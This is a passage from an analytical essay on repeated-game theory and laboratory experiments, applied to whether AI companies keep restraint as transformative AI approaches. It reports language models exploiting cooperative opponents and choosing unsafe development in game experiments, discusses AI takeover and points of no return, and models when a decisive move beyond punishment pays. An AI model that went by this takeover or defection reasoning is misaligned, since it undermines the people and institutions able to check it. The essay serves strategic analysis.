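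The departure is small in three senses. First, the players always know T to within a fixed number of rounds. Second, with probability 1 − ε they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT. In a game of 1,000 rounds with ε at 1%, there is a 99% chance that both players know the exact length, know that the other knows it, and so on for ten levels. Third, the number of rounds differs from its expected value by an exponentially small amount. In an earlier version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, the players know T to within a single round, but the result covers only Nash equilibria, which can rest on threats that no player would want to carry out.

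In Salmi's model, private knowledge can stop the induction. Each of two partners knows the round in which she will leave but not when the other will, and the partnership ends when the first one leaves. Suppose that working lowers a partner's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3. A partner whose last round is tomorrow plans to shirk then, but she still works today because the other partner probably doesn't expect the end so soon and will work tomorrow only if she works today.

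If the two dates are independent, cooperation lasts until someone's final round, as long as the chance that neither partner leaves is at least one in three each round. The same condition would apply if the partners knew nothing about their own dates. If both dates were public, the partners would not cooperate even in the first round.

The dates might also be linked, for example if a single event would end the partnership for both. Suppose they coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent. With the same payoffs, the simple strategy of working until the last round fails once α reaches 50%, because a partner near her own end then suspects that the other is near the end too. Salmi proves that a more complicated strategy can still sustain cooperation for any α below 100%. The partners cooperate for a long time and then, as their own dates approach, shirk with some probability. Each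 round in which one partner keeps working makes the other think it more likely that her partner's date is later.

Two AI companies could be in a similar position if each privately estimates when its systems will put it beyond punishment. Each might keep its promises for years because its rival could expect a longer future. But in Salmi's model, the partner who reaches her last round first shirks while the other is still working. With private knowledge, restraint is protected in the earlier rounds, but the last round is as dangerous as before and the victim has less warning.

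Her results also suggest that it matters how people learn about the end. She advises organisations facing major changes to consider telling employees privately, since they can keep cooperating as long as they aren't sure their colleagues also know. By the same reasoning, a forecast of transformative AI could weaken restraint more if both companies publicly accept it than if each believes it without being sure that the other does.

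Players may also know the game's length but be unsure which round they are in. In *Time Flies*, a set of slides on work in progress, Cheikbossian, Meloso and Sekeris suppose that each player's count could be one round too early, correct or one round too late. With their payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0 and a one-third chance of each possibility, consider a player who defects in what seems to be the final round. Over the last two rounds, that player gets 5 + 1 = 6 if it is really the second-last, 4 + 5 = 9 if it is the last, and 4 + 4 = 8 if the game is already over. The average is about 7.7, less than the 8 from cooperating throughout, so both players can cooperate to the end. Defecting would pay if the reward for mutual cooperation were 3 instead of 4. The result also fails if one of the players knows exactly which round it is.

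Neyman's and Salmi's theorems are less reassuring when only a few rounds remain. Salmi proves her result for strongly linked dates in the limit as the hazard falls to zero, where the partners expect a very long relationship. In Neyman's theorem, the order of mutual knowledge grows with the number of rounds, T. With 1,000 rounds and an ε of 1%, it is ten, but with three rounds εT is only 0.03, less than one level. Leaders who expect three more major releases could still keep cooperating if they were unsure enough of each other's forecasts, but they might need considerably more doubt than these theorems require in a long game.

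## What experiments show about known and uncertain ends

If a game has a known last round, backward induction predicts that nobody will cooperate in any round. Economists and psychologists have tested this by paying people, mostly students, small sums to play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. Many players cooperate anyway. Whether they cooperate less than people who don't know when the game will end depends on the round and on how many times they have played the whole game before.

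### Average cooperation

In 2005 the economist Pedro Dal Bó compared prisoner's dilemmas of exactly two or four rounds with ones that ended at random but lasted two or four rounds on average. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2025), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, report that he found more cooperation in the games that ended at random.

Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found no significant difference. In their experiment, 80 students in England each played one long game with a fixed partner. The temptation payoff was 1000, the reward for mutual cooperation 800, the punishment payoff 350 and the sucker's payoff 50, which gives a grim-trigger threshold of about 0.31. All pairs played at least 22 rounds. One group knew that the game would end there, and a second knew only that it would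 last at least that long. In the other two groups, the chance of another round after round 22 and each later round was one in six for one group and five in six for the other.

| Ending | Cooperation in rounds 1–22 | Rounds 1–19 | Rounds 20–22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known (round 22) | 41.8% | 44.2% | 27% |
| Unknown | 51.1% | 48.7% | 67% |
| Random, 1/6 chance of continuing | 60.0% | 61.8% | 48% |
| Random, 5/6 chance of continuing | 61.3% | 62.4% | 55% |

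(The last column follows from the other two.)

The gap between 42% and 61% could be due to chance, because each group had only ten pairs and the pairs behaved very differently from each other. With the known end, three pairs cooperated almost all the time and three almost never did. The experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable effect, so it doesn't contradict Dal Bó's result.

The group with the one-in-six chance tests whether an uncertain end can have the effect of a known one. From round 22 on, the chance of another round was well below 0.31, so in theory cooperation should fail there and unravel back to round 1. These students should then have cooperated no more than those who knew the last round, but they cooperated about as much as the group for whom cooperation was an equilibrium. Either they didn't reason backward from round 22, or they didn't expect their partners to.

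Normann and Wallace also discuss an objection by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Uhlich. The objection is that students know an experiment can't go on forever, so every laboratory game has a last possible round, and backward induction should apply even if the ending is random. If students reasoned this way, a random ending would make no difference. Dal Bó's result suggests that most don't, and that a last possible date has little effect on people when it is far off and nobody mentions it.

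### The last few rounds

Normann and Wallace did find one clear effect of the known end, a significant drop in cooperation in the last three rounds. None of the other endings led to a comparable drop.

Anderson and colleagues found the same pattern in a game about contributing to a common fund. They put 180 American students into groups of four. Each student received five tokens per round and earned $1 for every token kept. A token put into the fund paid 50 cents to each of the four members, including the contributor, so it cost the contributor a net 50 cents and brought the group $2. Grim trigger can sustain full contributions if the chance of another round is at least one in three. In one treatment, a die gave a five-in-six chance of another round. In the other two, the students knew the exact number of rounds, which was six in one treatment and eleven in the other.

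| Ending | Tokens in the first three rounds | In round 6 | In the last three rounds | Over the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, 6 rounds | 2.64 | 1.08 | 1.89 | 2.26 |
| Known, 11 rounds | 2.49 | 2.07 | 0.98 | 1.88 |
| Random | 2.78 | 2.20 | 2.75 | 2.72 |

Round 6 allows the cleanest comparison, because all the students still playing had the same amount of experience. Those who knew it was the last round contributed about half as much as those who knew they had five more to play. By backward induction both groups should have contributed nothing. The known end did reduce contributions, but mostly once it was close. (The late figures for the random ending are less reliable, since only five of the 15 groups were still playing in round 6.)

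An effect confined to the last few rounds lowers average cooperation more in short games than in long ones, which helps explain why experimenters disagree about averages. Suppose people with a known end behave exactly like people with an uncertain one until three rounds are left, and then stop cooperating. They would lose 14% of their cooperation in a 22-round game and 75% in a four-round game. Dal Bó's games were short, so even a brief end effect would have shown up clearly in his averages.

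Anderson and colleagues describe another experiment with this pattern, in which Tan and Wei had groups play either exactly ten rounds or a game with a 90% chance of continuing after each round. Average contributions over the whole game did not differ significantly, but contributions fell steeply towards the end when players knew which round would be the last.

If AI companies behaved like these students, a known date decades away would do little to weaken restraint today. But leaders who expect only three more major releases, and who can respond to each other only between releases, are already in the last three rounds.

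### What changes with experience

The students in both of these experiments played only one game, so they could not learn from an earlier ending. In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel re-examined earlier experiments with known endings and ran a new one in which people played many games in a row. Players gradually settled on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting afterwards. As they gained experience, the first defection came earlier. Cooperation unraveled backward from the end, as the theory predicts, but this happened over a series of games instead of through reasoning before the first move.

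According to Anderson and colleagues, Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude in the 2018 version of their survey that people generally cooperate more when the ending is random than when it is known, and that the gap widens as they play more. Experiments on trust have found a similar pattern. Engle-Warnick and Slonim compared trust games of exactly five rounds with games that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Inexperienced players were about equally trusting in both, but later in the experiment, players trusted each other less when the end was known.

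The leaders of AI companies will approach transformative AI only once, so they resemble the inexperienced students, who mostly cooperated until the end was near. The comparison is imperfect because leaders have years to think about the problem and can hire people to help. They may also have learned from smaller endings, such as partnerships that were about to expire. A leader could therefore work out in advance what students learn from being cheated in the last round of game after game.

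### A last round that could reward restraint

In theory, a known last round that can go well or badly can support restraint in the rounds before it. Fréchette and Yuksel tried a design of this kind. Their students played four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with shrinking payoffs, followed by a single, different game:

| | B chooses the good option | B chooses the bad option |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses the good option** | 50.6, 50.6 | 22.8, 34.2 |
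| **A chooses the bad option** | 34.2, 22.8 | 25.3, 25.3 |

Each player does best by matching the other, so both good and bad endings are equilibria. Two players could therefore plan to choose the good option only if both had cooperated in the first four rounds. In round four, defecting against a cooperator earned 3.4 points more than cooperating, but a bad ending lost a player 25.3 points, more than seven times as much. In theory, the threat of a bad ending was large enough to deter defection.

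In practice it stopped working as the students gained experience. Their choices in the final game no longer depended on what had happened earlier, and their behaviour in the first four rounds came to resemble behaviour in an ordinary game with a known end. A likely reason is that the punishment hurts both players, so both prefer to forgive a breach, as in the earlier example of mutual sabotage. This is evidence against the hope that fear of a disastrous final race would keep AI companies honest in the years before it, at least if the companies would still prefer to avoid the disaster after a breach.

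Fréchette and Yuksel also varied the expected length of the game while keeping the effective discount factor at 0.75. In the standard version, the game had a 75% chance of continuing after each round and lasted four rounds on average. In another version, students were certain to play four rounds, with payoffs shrinking by a quarter each time, before the 75% chance applied, and the game lasted seven rounds on average. In the longer game, more students defected throughout, fewer used grim trigger, and cooperation did not increase. This suggests that a longer expected relationship doesn't necessarily bring more restraint if the later part is worth less, though the shrinking payoffs may have affected the students in other ways.

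### Players who know different things about the end

In *Finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments without a commonly known end* (2012), Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke tested a larger departure from common knowledge of a game's length than the tiny one in Neyman's theorem. They gave each of two players a number. One number was the true length of the game and the other was five rounds too low, but neither player knew which one they had.

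A player with the number 15, for example, knows that the game will last either 15 or 20 rounds. The other player's number is 10 if the game lasts 15 rounds and 20 if it lasts 20. Both players know that the game is finite, and each knows that the other knows it, but the end is not common knowledge. Defecting throughout is still an equilibrium, and so is cooperating until the second-last round.

Many players kept cooperating after the round their own number indicated. This supports the idea that companies can show restraint even when each privately expects an end, as long as neither is sure what the other expects.

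The design also shows that the less-informed player can be exploited at the end. Suppose the true length is 20 rounds. Once round 15 has passed, the player with the number 15 knows that round 20 is the last. The player with the number 20 still thinks the game might last until round 25, and so has a reason to cooperate in round 20. The better-informed player can then exploit the other without fear of retaliation, as the partner who leaves first can in Salmi's model.

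### Trying to guess the last round

If the chance of another round is constant, a player who has reason to cooperate in the first round has the same reason in every later one. In ordinary experiments, researchers can't easily tell whether people understand this, because someone who stops cooperating may have lost faith in the other player. *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2021) removed this ambiguity by having 100 American students play 24 games each against a computer program and telling them that it followed grim trigger.

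Each student got 75 points when both cooperated, 30 when both defected, 120 for defecting against a cooperator and 15 for cooperating against a defector. The students always knew the chance of another round, which ranged from 10% to 70% across games. A student earned the most on average by cooperating in every round when that chance was above 50% and defecting in every round when it was below.

The students cooperated in 9.5% of first choices when the chance of continuing was 10%, and in 76% when it was 70%. Duffy and colleagues calculate from Dal Bó and Fréchette's data that cooperation among inexperienced people playing against each other would have risen only from about 46% to 56%. People may therefore care about the future more than ordinary experiments suggest, but act on it less when they aren't sure what the other player will do. If so, shorter timelines would reduce cooperation most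 among companies that otherwise trust each other, since companies that expect to be cheated already cooperate less.

But the students also became less cooperative as a game went on, even though neither the chance of continuing nor the program's strategy changed. After adjusting for the chance of continuing and for earlier defections, Duffy and colleagues estimate that students were about 12 percentage points less likely to cooperate in the third round than in the first, and almost 20 points less likely in the fourth.

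Duffy and colleagues suspect that some students were "sniping", which means trying to defect in the last round, when the program could no longer punish them. Perfect timing would have earned 4,680 points over the 24 games, compared with 4,050 for the best policy for someone who can't predict the end. Few students scored above 4,050. Students who tried sniping may have believed that a game was due to stop once it had lasted several rounds, as gamblers believe a roulette number is due to come up.

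The decline was steeper among students who did well on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures how well people avoid obvious mistakes. Among these students it was about 21 points in the third round and 29 in the fourth. Among the others it was too small to be statistically significant.

Something similar may have happened in Anderson and colleagues' random treatment, where contributions dipped to 1.83 tokens in round 5 and then recovered. They suggest that players expected about six rounds, defected just before the expected end, and then realised that the game might go on much longer. Only six groups reached round 5, so the dip could also be due to chance.

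These results qualify the reassuring conclusion about a constant hazard. A leader who thinks transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year might still come to feel that it is due and try to act just before it arrives. Restraint could then fail even though a correct calculation would support it.

When the chance of continuing was below 50%, students made the opposite mistake and cooperated too often in the first round. More than half cooperated at least once after they had already defected in the same game, which is pointless against grim trigger. Only two of the 100 followed the best policy throughout.

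### People in an idealised AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people who signed up online played rival companies, and the main analysis covers 338 of them. In each round, both players got 1 if both developed safely and 2 if both developed unsafely. If only one developed unsafely, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. At the end of the race, the player who had made more progress won a further 100, or each player got 50 if they tied.

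Unsafe development could also wipe out everything the winner had earned. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had developed unsafely, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Everyone played under the same uncertain ending rule, so the experiment shows how people behave under that rule when a big prize is at stake, but it can't show how a known end compares with an uncertain one.

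The table gives expected payoffs for a race of nine rounds, which is the average length, and the share of unsafe choices people made from round 2 on.

| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | One unsafe round against a rival who is always safe | Unsafe choices observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 103.0 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 99.4 | 56.4% |

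At a maximum risk of 10%, two players do slightly better if both are always unsafe, so unsafe choices in that group aren't a failure of cooperation. At 60% and 90%, they do far better if both are safe. But a single unsafe round is still very tempting, because it breaks the tie and wins the whole prize at little risk. The rival can restore the tie by also playing an unsafe round, unless the race ends first. Players therefore have a reason to wait and play their unsafe round in what they hope is the last round.

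People made unsafe choices more than half the time in every group. The rate of unsafe choices was almost identical at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, contrary to the preregistered hypothesis that people would be more careful at 90%. The rate was significantly higher at 10%, in a group that joined the experiment later.

The rival's previous choice mattered more. In one version of the statistical model, the odds of an unsafe choice more than doubled after the rival had made one. This fits the logic of repeated games, which people followed even though any round from the fifth on could have been the last.

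The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe behaviour is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If both players had been safe in the previous round, a player who was further ahead was less likely to make an unsafe choice. This effect was only just significant, and it wasn't significant in a version of the analysis that left out the player's first choice. If a player had been unsafe while the rival was safe, being further ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play. These analyses were exploratory and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

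### Language models in the same games

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) repeated the race with language models. Over the first five rounds, people made unsafe choices 56% of the time. Among seven models, the rate ranged from 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83% for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 were 22% and 33%.

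Claude Opus 5's average hides a very rigid policy. It made unsafe choices almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is close to what Pham and colleagues' game-theoretic benchmark predicts for those two groups. The benchmark also predicts that unsafe choices fall from 98% at a maximum risk of 60% to 2% at 90%, but people's rate of unsafe choices didn't change between those two levels. However, the benchmark includes only four simple strategies, and none lets a player stay safe for most of the race and then take a single unsafe step.

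A model's choices may also reveal little about strategy if the model can't follow the game. Pham and colleagues tested how well one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a round changed the state of the race and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The researchers did not give this test to the larger models, which may well do better.

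The models' instructions also had a very large effect. Unsafe choices were 50 to 98 percentage points more common when Pham and colleagues described the company's executive as most willing to take risks than when they described the executive as most cautious. People's measured willingness to take risks, however, had almost no connection with how they played. The models' behaviour is therefore weak evidence about how human leaders would act. It is more relevant to companies that let AI agents make such choices, because a few words in the instructions could decide how much restraint the agents show.

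In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments in which language models and ten fixed strategies, including grim trigger, played prisoner's dilemmas with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They varied the chance that a match ended after any round, setting it at 10% or 25% in the main tournaments and 75% in an additional one. Successful strategies got more copies in the next phase, and unsuccessful ones could die out.

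With these payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at 10% and 25% but not at 75%. Google's Gemini models adapted well to changing conditions and exploited cooperative opponents. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call catastrophic for them in hostile environments. In one tournament, Gemini drove out OpenAI's model and all but one of its other rivals.

The models explained each move, often mentioning how soon the match might end. In a match with a 25% chance of ending, Gemini cited that chance as a reason to "prioritize maximizing my points in the short term". That chance is too low to rule out cooperation in this game, but the opponent had already defected twice, which was a better reason to defect.

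Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of the four main combinations of model generation and ending chance only once, so some of the differences could be luck. They also used older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The tournaments show that language models can differ greatly in how they respond to a short future, but they don't show how today's models would respond.

### Small temptations and one very large prize

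The temptations in these experiments were mostly small compared with the punishment. In Normann and Wallace's game, a player who defected gained 200 points but then earned 450 fewer in every later round of mutual defection, so less than half a round of punishment cancelled the gain. In the game against the computer program, cancelling the gain took one round. It took six even in the second of Fréchette and Yuksel's games, where the temptation was too large for steady mutual cooperation. If the temptation payoff is 101 and the others are 3, 1 and 0, it takes 49. People who resist the smaller temptations may not resist one that large, whether the game's end is known or uncertain.

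The final prize in the idealised AI race was worth only £2, though this was large compared with the payoffs in each round. Students in Normann and Wallace's experiment earned £7.20 on average for about 45 minutes.

Restraint in a known last round is especially hard to interpret when the stakes are small. In the last round of Anderson and colleagues' six-round game, students still contributed an average of 1.08 tokens, which cost them about 54 cents. In the last round of the eleven-round game, they gave up about 24 cents. Some people will evidently pay a little to treat others decently when nobody can punish them, but we can't infer from such small sums how many would give up control of an industry or a country.

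Leaders of AI companies also differ from the students who usually take part in these experiments. Some may have become leaders because they take opportunities that others pass up. Others may feel bound by years of public promises to people they know, whereas students usually play against strangers they will never identify. A leader's decision also passes through boards, lawyers and engineers, any of whom might object. Some of these differences could make leaders less restrained than students and others could make them more so, so the experiments could overstate or understate leaders' restraint.

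In all of these games, a schedule or a random draw decided when play stopped. No player could end the game by taking the prize, or use a victory to permanently prevent the others from responding. Everyone kept their earnings, and the losers were no worse off than when they arrived. To test how people behave when they can make a last decisive move, an experimenter would at least have to let a player choose when to end the game and keep what the others would otherwise have earned. Even then, the player would know that the laboratory, the university and the courts would still exist the next day.

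## Whether anyone could recognise the last decisive move

An experimenter who built such a game would tell the player that taking the prize ends the game. Nobody will tell the leader of an AI company which move is decisive, so the leader would have to judge whether transformative AI is near, whether a particular move would put them beyond punishment, and whether the people who could stop the move have seen the same opportunity.

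If leaders can't tell which move is the last decisive one, there is less reason to fear that restraint will collapse at that point, because they might not notice they have reached it. But those meant to punish a breach face the same difficulty, and it may hamper them more.

### The argument that no alarm will sound

The best-known argument that no clear warning will come is *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Latané and Darley ran in 1968. Groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, students responded 75% of the time when alone and 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

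Yudkowsky's explanation is that people try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so everyone sees calm faces. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but people leave when they hear one because they know everyone else has heard it too and won't think them foolish for leaving.

Yudkowsky argues that nothing short of a working AGI will serve as an alarm that AGI is close, partly because even the people closest to a breakthrough can misjudge it badly. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky says that not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the answer is fifty years away or two.

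Yudkowsky also argues that people can always explain a sign away. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that chess was easier for a machine than they had thought. Forecasts are also unreliable, since they can change with the wording of the question. In a survey he cites, AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at all work within 44 years under one wording and within 121 years under another.

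Two famous misjudgements don't tell us how often experts are wrong, since few people remember inventors who correctly predicted that they were two years from success. Yudkowsky also accepts that Fermi knew what was coming by the time he was three months from success, while most other physicists didn't. If AI follows that pattern, only insiders will get a warning, and it will be short.

Part of the prediction already looks wrong. Yudkowsky expected the heads of major research groups to keep dismissing the danger almost until the end. But The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call for a slowdown in 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. So prominent people can now say in public that they see signs of danger, but they haven't agreed on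 how close it is or what to do about it.

The lack of an alarm affects punishers and leaders differently. Staff who might strike, or governments that might impose sanctions together, need to know that others will join in. A leader who wants to exploit an opportunity needs only enough confidence to act, and might prefer that nobody else shared it. (Between two rivals, by contrast, a lack of common knowledge about the end can help to sustain restraint.)

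### What the measures of late 2026 show

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes one of the most widely cited measures of AI progress. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve relating that time to an AI agent's chance of success. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human expert time, at which it succeeds half the time.

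By early 2026 the best models could do so many of METR's test tasks that its time-horizon estimates had become fragile. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the results increasingly depended on choices in the analysis, and correcting one mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR then added longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the update in November as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

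*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models did much worse where success depends on judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

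Even if a leader knew that the trend would continue exactly, they would still need to know how long a task AI must handle before it becomes transformative.

| Length of task | Doublings from one week | Time needed at 3.6 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 2.1 | 7.5 months |
| One year | 5.6 | 20 months |
| Ten years | 9.0 | 32 months |

The possible dates run from the middle of 2027 to the middle of 2029. A 20% error in today's horizon would move each date by only about five weeks, so better measurement of the trend would do little to settle the date. This trend may also be the wrong one to extend if transformative AI requires good judgment about open-ended problems.

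Company figures from ordinary work are lower. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of its agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. If the models METR tested can do a week's work about as reliably as OpenAI's agents do two to four hours of it, the task lengths differ at least tenfold, which is about a year of progress at METR's rate.

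The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such data undermine the forecasts of imminent superintelligence. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, and that the gap between forecasts and real work is growing. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents can complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend predicts. Progress looks faster at lower success rates. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so by that standard the length they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

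METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. Its main result, according to the Indian Express article, is that Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, on the company's version of a broad capability index. METR attributes most of the speedup to the use of AI in research, and Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) puts that share at about 80%.

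The width of that interval matters when estimating the end date. If transformative AI was four years away at the old pace, it is about 2.7 years away at 1.5 times that pace and 1.4 years away at 2.8 times. Both estimates would be shorter if the pace kept rising.

Forecasts from this evidence differ widely. In *Ny AI-rapport väcker skräck*, the Swedish news site Omni quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project as very worried that humanity could lose control of its future within three to twelve months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. But in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he also lists reasons this might not happen, such as new bottlenecks or mistaken estimates. Naam reads the year's data as a reason to expect much slower progress.

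Specialists have recently underestimated the speed of progress too. Mowshowitz reports that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures what models can do without writing out their reasoning. The researchers' median forecast, from data up to April 2026, was that the horizon for such tasks could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. By September 2026, they estimated that Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. They couldn't narrow the range because Astra could already do nearly all of their tasks.

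A company can try to give itself a warning by defining a threshold in advance. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its July models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, goes further in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, saying that on her reading Anthropic has already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Four months after the models existed, people with unusually good access could still disagree about whether the threshold had been crossed.

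### Points of no return that nobody notices

A leader who knew that transformative AI was close might still not know which action would settle the outcome. In *The date of AI Takeover*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo distinguishes the day an AI visibly takes over from the day it becomes too late to prevent the takeover. He calls the second a "point of no return" and thinks it might come years before any obvious milestone.

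In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a laboratory has a superhuman system that nobody knows how to control. Rivals will soon build their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger. In another, much weaker systems earn so much money that political opposition makes it impossible to slow down. In a third, AI persuasion tools have damaged public debate so badly that governments and AI projects can't take the risk seriously. He adds that people may lose their influence gradually, over several years, and that this may have started already.

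Kokotajlo draws a historical comparison in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, and others could do little to reverse this. Yet world economic growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Anyone who relied on growth figures to detect the shift in power would have been at least 150 years late. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy and accepts that with AI, the point of no return could also come after growth accelerates.

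Points of no return like these can pass without anyone making a last decisive move. In the example of profitable weaker systems, many companies might each take a small step, and none would ever have the chance to win everything with a single breach. The threat of punishment fades, and companies may keep holding back for a while afterwards out of habit.

Leaders could find out that the threat of punishment has faded by breaking a minor promise and seeing whether anyone reacts. Regulators who ignore small breaches to save their effort for a serious one also teach companies that punishment has become unlikely. Enforcing minor rules may therefore be worth more than the direct harm from breaking them would suggest.

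Whether a situation can be reversed also depends on who is trying to reverse it. A company might be out of its rivals' reach while a government could still cut off its electricity. A comment on *AI timelines and points of no return* raises a related difficulty about "soft" points of no return, where governments could switch the AI systems off but lack the will to do so. Political will can return, so a leader who acts because governments seem passive today may be punished by a more determined government next year.

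### The claim that the view clears before the end

In *AI endgame*, Zach Stein-Perlman, a researcher on AI strategy, expects leaders to understand their situation better as the end approaches. He compares this to the endgame in a board game, when few pieces remain and players can calculate what each move leads to instead of relying on rules of thumb, as they did earlier. He thinks AI laboratories are likely to learn which of them are ahead, by roughly how much, and whether a small lead makes a large difference. They may also become more aware of the risks.

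He hopes this could make cooperation easier. A pause that looked unattractive earlier might suit every laboratory once the danger is clear. A laboratory could also show the others that it has a powerful new model and ask them to be more open in return, which it can't do before the model exists.

Replies to the post point out that the situation may never become clearer, especially if new capabilities appear unpredictably or progress depends on fresh insights. Chess games often end before an endgame. One commenter suggests wars and elections are better comparisons, and doubts that people see more clearly towards the end of those. Stein-Perlman agrees that the situation may not become clearer, and says only that people should plan for the possibility that it will.

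Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, is less hopeful about cooperation at that stage. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI*, he expects delaying AGI to be harder in the endgame than it is now, because many powerful actors will probably see a sprint to the finish as feasible. He doesn't believe the endgame has already begun, but thinks it is hard to be very confident about this.

Clarity can help or hurt, depending on what it shows the leaders. Two companies that find they are level and face the same danger may slow down together, but a company that finds it could win safely has less reason to. Stein-Perlman's offer to show a powerful model is also more attractive to a company with a small lead, which fears a race, than to one whose lead the others can't close.

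Evidence from Anthropic suggests that inside access didn't bring much clarity, at least up to late 2026. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Staff impressions were also a poor guide to the pace of progress. Employees who used the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, while the models were improving only about twice as fast. Both figures could be accurate, since progress also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. But a leader who relied on staff impressions would probably expect the end too soon.

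### A move is last only if it succeeds

A leader doesn't have to be certain of any of this before acting. Suppose a leader is considering a move that would put them beyond punishment if it worked. If it fails, the others will know what the leader tried to do and can still punish it.

Let p be the chance of success, and let V, W and L be the values to the leader of holding back, winning and failing. The leader holds back if

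V ≥ pW + (1 − p)L.

Rearranging gives the chance of success above which an attempt pays:

p > (V − L)/(W − L).

With V = 10, W = 30 and L = −20, the threshold is 30/50, or 0.6, so the leader needs to be fairly confident of success before trying.

Suppose the leader comes to expect transformative AI soon. There is less time to benefit from good relations or suffer from punishment, so V falls to 3 and L shrinks to −6. The prize is still worth 30, because the leader expects to keep it after the end. The threshold is then 9/36, or 0.25, so a leader can have reason to make the attempt even when they think it will probably fail.

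Each change lowers the threshold on its own, to 0.46 if only V falls and to 0.44 if only L shrinks. If the prize also lost 70% of its value, all three values would shrink in proportion and the threshold would stay at 0.6, so the danger arises because the prize keeps its value after the end while the punishment does not.

Short timelines reduce how sure a leader must be that the moment for a decisive move has come. Suppose the move works only if the AI is capable enough and nobody is ready to stop it, and that these conditions are independent. If the leader needs a chance of success, p, of 0.6 and is equally sure of both conditions, they must be about 77% sure of each. If short timelines lower the required p to 0.25, being 50% sure of each is enough. It would therefore be a mistake to rely on leaders' uncertainty to hold them back.

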